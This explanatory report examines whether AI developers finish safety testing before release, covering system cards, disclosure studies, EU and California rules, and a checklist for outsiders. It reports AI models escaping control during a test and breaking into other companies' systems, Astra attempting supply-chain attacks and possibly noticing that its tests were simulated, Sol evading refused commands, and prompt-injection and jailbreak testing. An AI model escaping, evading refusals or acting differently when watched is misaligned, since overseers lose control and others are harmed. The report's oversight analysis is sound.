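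The Thinking card may therefore be good enough for Pro, depending on how OpenAI ran the tests. If its testers allowed many attempts and counted the best one, their results already cover much of what Pro adds. OpenAI has accepted that the difference sometimes matters. It tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology because the Thinking model was close to the High threshold and running attempts in parallel could raise the score.

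On 23 April 2026, seven weeks after launching GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI explained its position more clearly in the system card for its next model, GPT-5.5. It wrote that it generally treats the main model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately when the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI didn't present this as a reply to the post, and because the card describes GPT-5.5, it can't establish what OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Pro.

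The risk from the missing results was probably small. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.4 Thinking the protections it requires for High capability in cybersecurity, so a higher Pro score would have required stronger protections only if it had reached Critical. Mahajan and the co-author thought it "highly unlikely" that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards. There are published results for the underlying model, but no public evidence shows whether the Pro setting was tested separately.

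### What a count of 857 Chinese releases found

The cases so far involve closely watched American companies. In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a much broader count, covering 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The figures below come from The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

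| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first, so the results for the other 22 came out after launch. The remaining 13 releases were among neither the 31 nor the 813. Presumably their developers had published something about safety that did not meet the researchers' standard.

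Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers recorded when each model first became public, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. Their standard was fairly strict, requiring a figure or a substantive finding on something such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or attempts to get around the safeguards. A general statement that the company had trained the model to be safe, or had evaluated it, did not count.

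The researchers also didn't apply one model's result to related models. If Harrow, the invented developer, released a model in six sizes and published safety results only for the largest, only one of its six releases would count as having a result, and Harrow would score 17%. If it had released only the largest size, it would have scored 100% for the same safety work. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages partly because companies name and divide their versions differently.

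The rule is reasonable for a study of what readers can check about a particular model, but the 3.6% doesn't show how often Chinese companies publish results for their most powerful models. The 857 releases include 116 research models and go back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published tests for dangerous capabilities. Many of the releases were probably never near the frontier.

SemiAnalysis also cautioned that a model may still have been tested even if it found no results, because it had searched only certain documents and companies could have tested in private. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a translated Reuters report, also stresses that the study measured public disclosure rather than internal testing. For most of the 813 releases, there is therefore no public evidence of whether they were tested.

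In a general document about its models, DeepSeek says that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk. This is some evidence that it tests its models, but users can't learn from the document how a particular model performed, or whether DeepSeek tested it before or after release.

The study also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results from dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control. Small and old models don't affect this finding, so it is better evidence of a gap than the 3.6% figure.

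Some of these companies also had no public list of tests to finish. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. But the institute's reviewers praised some Chinese practices, including mandatory incident reporting, which gave Chinese firms stronger accountability than Western ones on some measures.

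Outside testers can sometimes supply missing results. When the US government's testing centre, CAISI, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for agent security. CAISI ran the tests itself, hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether the model would carry them out. A customer can use CAISI's results, but they don't show what Z.ai knew when it released the model.

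SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its study doesn't show how much worse Chinese disclosure is. American companies publish cards for some major launches, but they would probably also score below 100% under the same rules. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, would count as a release without a result of its own. The published figures also combine almost six years of releases, so they don't show whether Chinese companies have improved.

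### Whether the practice has improved since 2025

Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). handyai found benchmark scores in the launch materials but no model card. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch, and the company revised it on 20 July.

The Grok 4.5 model card came late, six days after the model's release, but a year earlier, more than a week after Grok 4's release, Fortune was still asking whether that model had a card. Since a close test of one dangerous ability can take up to two weeks, SpaceXAI had probably run at least its longer tests before Grok 4.5 went on sale, though it could have run shorter ones afterwards. The company's next card, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, has sections on bypassing safeguards, refusing weapons requests, child safety, self-harm and sycophancy.

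| Model | First outside access | Safety report | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Completed no earlier than late June 2024 | Published later; outside testing continued after launch, but it is unclear whether required tests did |
| o1 | December 2024 | At launch, partly on an earlier checkpoint | Unfinished for the release version, unless OpenAI repeated the tests |
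| Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Published later; unclear when testing finished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Finished but published later, on Google's word |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned at launch | No public evidence either way at launch |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Later, after at least a week | Published later; unclear when testing finished |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Only for the underlying model | No public evidence either way for the Pro setting |
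| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Published later; testing probably mostly finished |

Delays at the large American companies seem to have become shorter. OpenAI, for example, published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model. It also reports on updates and smaller versions of its main models more often than it did when it released GPT-4.1. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra and another for an October update to GPT-6 Luna.

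These cases are few, and most attracted attention because something was missing, so they can't establish an industry trend. Companies may be publishing sooner because California now requires it, rather than because they have come to see late reports as a problem.

Developers have made less visible progress on testing and describing the exact version that customers get, as Google's late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro show. OpenAI has improved by explaining when it uses one set of results for two products, but Pro customers still rely on the company to judge when separate tests are necessary.

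Meta's practice is harder to judge. In April 2025 critics complained that its model card for Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. In October 2026 the company claimed that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude, but it hadn't said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Publishing them would let others remove the model's refusals, so until Meta announces a decision, outsiders can't tell whether it needs to test the model without them.

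## What laws and government agreements require about timing

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, no American or European law set a date by which it had to publish one. By December 2026, two sets of rules dealt with timing. The European Union's code of practice commits the companies that signed it to do a full risk assessment before they put a model on sale in Europe. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day of release. Government testers in the United States and Britain still need developers' consent, at least formally.

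| | Must tests be finished before release? | Must results be public by then? | Who sees them? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | No; a public summary only where necessary | The EU's AI Office, in some cases up to 15 business days late | The Commission can demand information, order a recall or impose a fine |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Yes, in summary | Everyone | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
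| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No | Federal officials, if the developer agrees | Nothing, because access is voluntary |
| UK testing | No | No | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Nothing |
| Promises of 2023 and 2024 | Yes, by promise | Reports promised, without a date | The public, in part | Bad publicity |

### Europe: assess first, report to the regulator

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. By default, this group includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to meet them for older models.

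The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. The code's safety and security chapter contains the timing rules. The Commission publishes the official version as a PDF, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

Under Measure 1.2, a company that has signed the code must complete a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". The company identifies the severe risks the model could pose, analyses each one, partly by testing the model, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only once it has judged the risks acceptable. A company that released a model while its required biology tests were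 still running would break the code, even if the results later turned out well.

The code also fixes part of the list of tests by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can add risks but can't drop any of these four. It must also settle its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, which makes it harder to shorten the list of tests in the last days before a launch.

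A company doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. This helps a developer like OpenAI, which uses one model's results to cover a second product built on it. However, some changes can undermine an earlier assessment, and Measure 7.6 lists an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer as one example. If a developer deliberately makes such a change and it materially weakens the case for the model's safety, the developer must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version. This rule could apply to a setting like GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on how much the extra computing adds.

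Calling a release a preview makes little difference under the European AI Act, because a company places a model on the European market when it first supplies it there commercially, whether or not it charges. But the deadline for a full assessment applies to that market, so a company can give a model to American customers first. Anthropic described its Claude Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On that description, the European deadline had not yet arrived. The code still requires lighter tests throughout development, and a company must judge the risks acceptable before it continues to develop or use a model internally.

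The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.7, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, releases a model in Europe on Monday 2 March. It could deliver the full report as late as Monday 23 March, but the interim report must already explain in detail why Harrow considers the risks acceptable, how much margin for error it allowed and whether outside evaluators influenced its decision. Harrow would struggle to write that honestly before finishing its tests. The three-week extension applies only to the full report and doesn't change the date of the assessment.

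The AI Office learns much more from a full report than the public usually does from a system card. The developer must describe the versions it is releasing, all the relevant test results and the access it gave outside evaluators. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each relevant test. An official with this report could probably settle most disputes about which version a company had tested, such as the one over OpenAI's o1.

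A company could follow the code and still publish nothing for customers by launch day. Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks, and it sets no deadline. The company may remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers from the summary. It needn't publish anything about a model that counts as similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

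Outside evaluators have somewhat more protection after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to a new model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company generally can't delay an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. This gives it about six weeks to fix a weakness, during which customers might use the model without knowing about the problem.

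### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 21 companies and organisations that the Commission lists as full signatories of the EU code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the chapter relevant to safety testing. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. None of the nine Chinese companies whose releases SemiAnalysis counted are on the list.

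A company that hasn't signed still has to obey the AI Act if it offers a model in Europe, but it can show compliance another way, so it isn't bound by the 15-day limit or the list of four risks. A buyer who wants to know what Meta had to finish before a release would have to look at Meta's own framework and the more general wording of the Act.

The European Commission could do little about a breach in the first year, because its powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls only began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission plans to focus on whether companies that signed the code follow it, and Bertuzzi reported that these companies could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.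 But following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act, according to the code's stated objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

Enforcement will depend on whether the AI Office has enough people to read the reports closely. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models, and supported expanding the office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also found that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. If the office is overstretched, a company could submit a long report on time without anyone checking it before customers start using the model.

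### California: publish by release, test as promised

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model or a substantially changed version of an old one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. The requirement applies to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold.

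Under the statute, deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying", or for combining with other software. The definition doesn't mention general availability, so a preview that outsiders can use should count from its first day, as should access for selected partners who use the model in their own work. It excludes access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Companies and critics will probably disagree about that exception, because partners often do real work with a model and report its faults at the same time.

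The basic report gives the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company, most of which has little to do with safety. A large developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card can serve as the report if it includes all this.

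The statute requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it doesn't specify which tests the developer must run. The framework has to describe how the company assesses whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A company therefore breaks the law if it skips a biology test that its framework requires before each release, but it may not be breaking the law if the framework doesn't require one.

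SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't require them to be demanding. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, three didn't set out when or how often the company would test. A prosecutor would find it hard to show that a company with such a framework had tested too late. Similarly, a company that used no outside evaluators can meet the part of its duty to publish that covers outside testing by reporting that it used none.

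A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could loosen a testing rule and release a model under the new rule before telling the public. An outsider who reads the published framework on launch day therefore can't be certain that it is the version the company followed.

The summaries cover only catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out largely by itself, or a model escaping human control. This definition would exclude both the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update and a chatbot's bad replies to one suicidal user. A card can therefore meet the statute's requirements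 without mentioning any of the risks that most customers are likely to encounter.

A staff analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of its predecessor, SB 1047. According to another Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release, along with outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, lawmakers settled for requiring publication instead of testing.

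SB 53 still gives outsiders a protection they lacked in 2025 by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A covered company could now be penalized if its spokesperson falsely claims that it finished its weapons tests before release. A claim that these tests were finished before release is therefore somewhat better evidence than the one Google made about Gemini 2.5 Pro, though outsiders still can't check it for themselves.

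### Whether California has enforced the deadline

Grok 4.5 may be a test of the rule, because its model card is dated six days after its July 2026 launch. If the model and SpaceXAI are above the statute's thresholds, the card was late. The date doesn't prove a breach, though, because SpaceXAI may have published the required summaries elsewhere by launch day.

Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report, but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above $500 million, and is negligible for the richest developers. A finding that they had broken a safety law might cost them more, particularly with government customers.

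The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken action against OpenAI over how it tested its models, not over a late report. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. He then subpoenaed the company, and his department is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

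California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither the CBS News nor the Associated Press report mentions SB 53.

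The older laws may suit the case better. SB 53 mainly covers what a company publishes, but OpenAI's models broke out during a test, while one of them was still unreleased. An order to give up profits could also cost far more than $1 million.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems, so the choice of defendant may look unfair, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had been escaping before the attack. The state still has to prove its claims. If it does, developers will have to show that their pre-release tests are safe to run as well as complete.

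SB 53 also gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. A break-in that hurts nobody may not count, unless the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code covers more incidents, and its deadlines here are shorter. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

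Buyers won't learn much from either system. California's public records law doesn't cover the individual reports or the summaries that large developers send the state about risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027.

Other states have their own measures, including Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026. The law therefore can't have required anything of the releases described so far. Federal law could also override state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Bonta's office has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

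### Washington: voluntary access, with pressure

The federal government has no general rule that a developer must finish testing before release. A June 2026 executive order provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the framework that implements the order, so outsiders can't look up which tests officials run or whether participating companies must wait for the results.

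Thirty days include 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that offered the full period would roughly match the 20 business days that the European code treats as appropriate for most tests. But the order sets 30 days as the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part.

The federal testing centre, CAISI, has worked with developers under voluntary agreements since 2024, when it had a different name. Its work can help buyers when it or the developer publishes it, as with the agent-security tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But a developer's statement that it "gave the government access" shows only that officials could have tested the model, not that they finished testing or were satisfied with the results.

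In practice, the government has had more influence than a voluntary scheme would give it. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July 2026 the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

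Both accounts could be true. Officials may have no formal approval process and still make requests that a company would be unwise to refuse. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the administration's request. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for 18 days after a government order. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to cooperate.

Customers can't tell from this influence whether testing was finished. Officials may ask a company to limit a release because a test result worries them, or because they want time to repair government computers before attackers get the model, and customers see the same restricted launch either way. With a published rule, customers would at least know which tests a company had to complete before it could sell the model more widely.

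### Britain: waiting for the Americans

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many of the leading models before release, but only because developers let it. The experts who drafted the European safety chapter cited it as an example to follow in hiring skilled staff, but noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Developers can refuse access without breaking any rule, and the institute can't delay a launch.

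In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Mint. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the stated reason was to secure American systems before the companies share the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

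Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still got some of the world's most capable models before release, and had tested GPT-6 Astra. A US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". It isn't clear whether US officials had reviewed Astra before the British testers received it.

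The American argument is partly convincing for models that are good at hacking. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, giving it to more organisations increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. A short head start would let officials fix the most important systems. But Britain uses much of the same software, and its testers can find dangers that others miss.

The request also leaves less time for outside testers, who already have too little. Suppose Harrow gives US officials its model 30 days before launch, and they take 20 days. The British institute would then have at most ten days. If the Americans took the full 30 days, Harrow would have to delay the launch, which no law requires, or go ahead without the British tests.

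A missing British result is therefore harder for buyers to interpret than it was before September 2026. It might have suggested then that the developer was avoiding scrutiny or had run out of time, but now it may mean only that the developer did what the White House asked. Buyers can ask the developer which government bodies tested the model, when they did so, and whether any asked for more time.

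### Promises without deadlines

In July 2023, before any of these laws, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary promises to the White House. They said they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and would publish reports on all significant new public releases that included the safety evaluations they had carried out. Critics accused Google of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro because of these promises.

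The companies didn't promise to publish by any particular date, so Google could argue that its late report kept the promise. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in 2025 when it declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to assess their models' risks before deploying them, and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In December 2025, ten months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from the company.

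Z.ai faced no penalty under the Seoul commitments because they don't contain any. The commitments still gave critics a written standard to hold companies to, and the European code and SB 53 later turned the promise to publish a framework into a firmer duty. The promises were most effective with companies that had a reputation to protect and attentive customers.

The US government returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

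The outside auditor could matter most for timing, because an auditor with access to a company's records could compare the date each required test ended with the date the first customer got the model. No outsider can do this from a system card. Customers would benefit only if the auditor published the result, and a company that disliked the result could leave the accord without breaking any law.

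## How an outsider can tell whether testing was finished

Until an auditor publishes such a comparison, buyers and journalists have to make their own from public documents, most of which are free and easy to find. Developers revise these documents after launch, cover several models in one card and use words such as "preliminary" in more than one sense, so it helps to work through them in a fixed order.

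### The checks, in order

1. Write down the model's exact name, any version date, and the day people outside the company first used it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 and updated it in October, so the name alone could mean either version. If the developer widened access in steps, use the first step.

2. Find the system card and its original date. A smaller model may have only an appendix in a larger model's card. Look up the earliest copy in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine and compare it with the current one. Read the change log if there is one, but don't assume that it lists every edit.

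3. Check that the results are for the version on sale and include its strongest setting. A developer may let customers choose how long a model reasons, or how many copies of it work on a task together. A test at a low setting doesn't cover a high one.

4. Open the developer's safety framework, list the tests or risk areas it requires before release, and mark each as reported, partly reported or absent. A summary of a withheld report counts as partly reported, and so does a result borrowed from another model. Save a copy of the framework, because the developer may change it.

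5. Look for the dates of testing. Few developers give them, but readers can often work out a range. If a test uses a software flaw that became public in August, nobody can have finished that test before August. If the developer quotes the result on 1 September, it had run the test by then.

6. Read what the external evaluators published themselves, and note which version they had, for how long and with which safeguards on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with some safety filters switched off, according to AISI's *Incident Report* on a cyber test that went wrong in July 2026. Its results may therefore describe a model that ordinary customers can't get.

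7. Assign one of the four cases: finished and published by release, finished but published later, unfinished at release, or no public evidence either way. Add how confident you are.

An outsider can rate confidence in a claim that testing was finished as high, moderate or low. Confidence is high if the developer published results for every required risk area by the time of release and at least one outside tester's account supports the timing. It is moderate if the results come only from the developer, or if the developer has explained some gaps. It is low if the only evidence is the company's own statement, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

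If a developer admits that required tests were still running, an outsider can be highly confident that testing was unfinished, because a company has little reason to make up such an admission. A finding of "no public evidence either way" doesn't need a confidence level, because it describes the evidence rather than the testing.

### Which evidence counts most

Dated results from an independent tester are the strongest evidence that testing was finished. Dated results in the developer's model card come next, then a statement without results that the company tested the model, and last, no statement at all.

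This order reflects how far to trust each kind of evidence, not how much it covers. An independent tester can show that it tested a model for cyberattacks in August, but it usually can't show that the developer finished its own biology tests. Readers nearly always need the developer's card to see the full list of required tests. An outside result is also more convincing on the tester's own website than in the developer's card, where the developer may control what appears.

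A card published on release day is good evidence that the tests it reports were run before release, even if it gives no test dates. Unless the company invented the results, it must have run the tests before publishing the card. A card published six weeks after release could include tests run at any time in those six weeks, so readers need dates to tell which tests were run before release.

A bare statement that the model was tested is much weaker evidence, because a company that hadn't finished testing could make it too. Suppose that developers finish testing before 70 of every 100 launches, and that they say they tested the model in 63 of those 70 launches and in 18 of the other 30. Someone who hears the statement should then put the chance that testing was finished at 63 in 81, or 78%, which is only slightly above the original 70%.

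Now suppose that 42 of the 70 publish full results on release day, and that only one of the 30 appears to do so, perhaps by testing the wrong version. A full card on release day would then raise the chance that testing was finished to 42 in 43, or 98%. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two answers depends less on them than on how easily a developer with unfinished tests could produce the same evidence.

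A missing safety disclosure is more informative when the company usually publishes one. If a developer has published a card with every major model for two years and then releases one without a card, something has changed, and the reason is worth investigating. Most of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted had no safety disclosure, so another release without one from the same companies reveals almost nothing about their testing.

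### Reading the wording of a card

"Preliminary" can describe a test result or a pass mark. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would scale up testing of GPT-6 Astra before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its "preliminary evaluations" could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, and it was still testing before making a final determination, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary". On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it "now believe[s]" Astra meets the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had released the model in mid-August, it would have done so before testing was finished, by its own account.

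In the Astra card, OpenAI also "preliminarily" set a pass mark of 0.600 for a test in which the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI had finished the test but hadn't settled how high a score would be worrying, so its verdict on Astra's score is provisional.

Words like "ongoing", "currently" and "we continue" indicate unfinished testing only if they describe a required test. When OpenAI published the card, AISI was "currently performing follow-up experiments" to learn whether Astra misbehaved because it had detected that its targets were simulated. Those experiments were extra research that OpenAI's framework didn't depend on.

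OpenAI's post of 1 September is harder to interpret. The company had judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, yet it wrote that "we are performing a new wave of red-teaming" (attacking the model to find weaknesses). OpenAI has to assess safeguard tests, among other things, before a launch. Two days later, it wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had "performed new rounds of automated red-teaming" with its latest attackers. The change of tense suggests that the wave ended in those two days, though OpenAI gave no date.

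In 2025, Google described its missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report as "forthcoming". An outsider can't tell from that word whether testing was finished, because the tests behind a forthcoming report may have ended a month ago or may still be running. An outsider can ask when the last required test ended, and a company that has finished should be able to answer in one line.

An "early checkpoint" or "early snapshot" is a version the developer later changed, so it may have been less capable than the one on sale, as happened with o1. The Astra card says Apollo Research received a "near-final, representative version". That is better, but "representative" means that somebody judged the remaining changes didn't matter. Readers can ask what those changes were.

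Claims that testers found nothing also need careful reading. OpenAI reported that four private firms found no jailbreaks (ways around the model's refusals) "that met these criteria". To qualify, an attack had to make the model do something OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much the attack had reduced the model's ability to do the work. The firms may have found lesser weaknesses. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that made Astra help with writing attack code, and the company says it added protections against them.

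### GPT-6 Astra, checked from its documents

Astra's public record is unusually full. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 to its first outside users, organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What appeared | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 August | OpenAI's first statements on Astra's cyber abilities | Testing had begun, and the verdict was open |
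| 18 August | OpenAI's post on pacing development | The verdict was still open |
| 1 September | OpenAI's post on Astra's capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI had reached its cyber verdict and judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Release, system card and safety overview | Results were public on release day |
| 9, 22 and 29 September | Revisions to the card | The current card differs from the original |
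| 28 September | AISI's own report | An outside tester gave its own account |

The revisions show why an archived copy is useful. In the launch-day safety overview, the paragraph calling Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol ends with the finding that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. In the current card, OpenAI has added a sentence pointing readers to the limits of those tests. On 9 September it also expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Someone reading the card today could easily assume that the first customers saw all these cautions.

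The software security company Socket had made a similar point by 8 September in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, writing that the results didn't establish that Astra would reliably stay within its limits everywhere. OpenAI's revision improved the card but doesn't show when OpenAI tested the model. However, a company can add a late test result to a card as easily as it can add a caution.

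Published test scores can also change. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refused command in 5% of runs. On 22 September OpenAI published results from a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol's figure was 7.3%. OpenAI also warns that the older models in its comparison columns may be later versions than the ones it first launched. Sol's own card is therefore the better source for what OpenAI found when it released Sol.

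#### Version, settings and required tests

OpenAI did test a very strong setting in one trial, where experts gave Astra the highest reasoning effort, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break into a widely used browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a copy that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas.

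The evidence about which version was tested is weaker. SecureBio had pre-release checkpoints and Apollo had the near-final one. For most of its own tests, OpenAI writes only "Astra", without identifying the checkpoint. OpenAI built a few of these tests after training had ended, so they can't have used a version from the middle of training.

OpenAI's framework tracks three areas of risk, and the card gives results and a rating for each: High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity, and below High for AI self-improvement. All three therefore count as reported. The safeguards count as partly reported because the public gets only a summary of the internal report.

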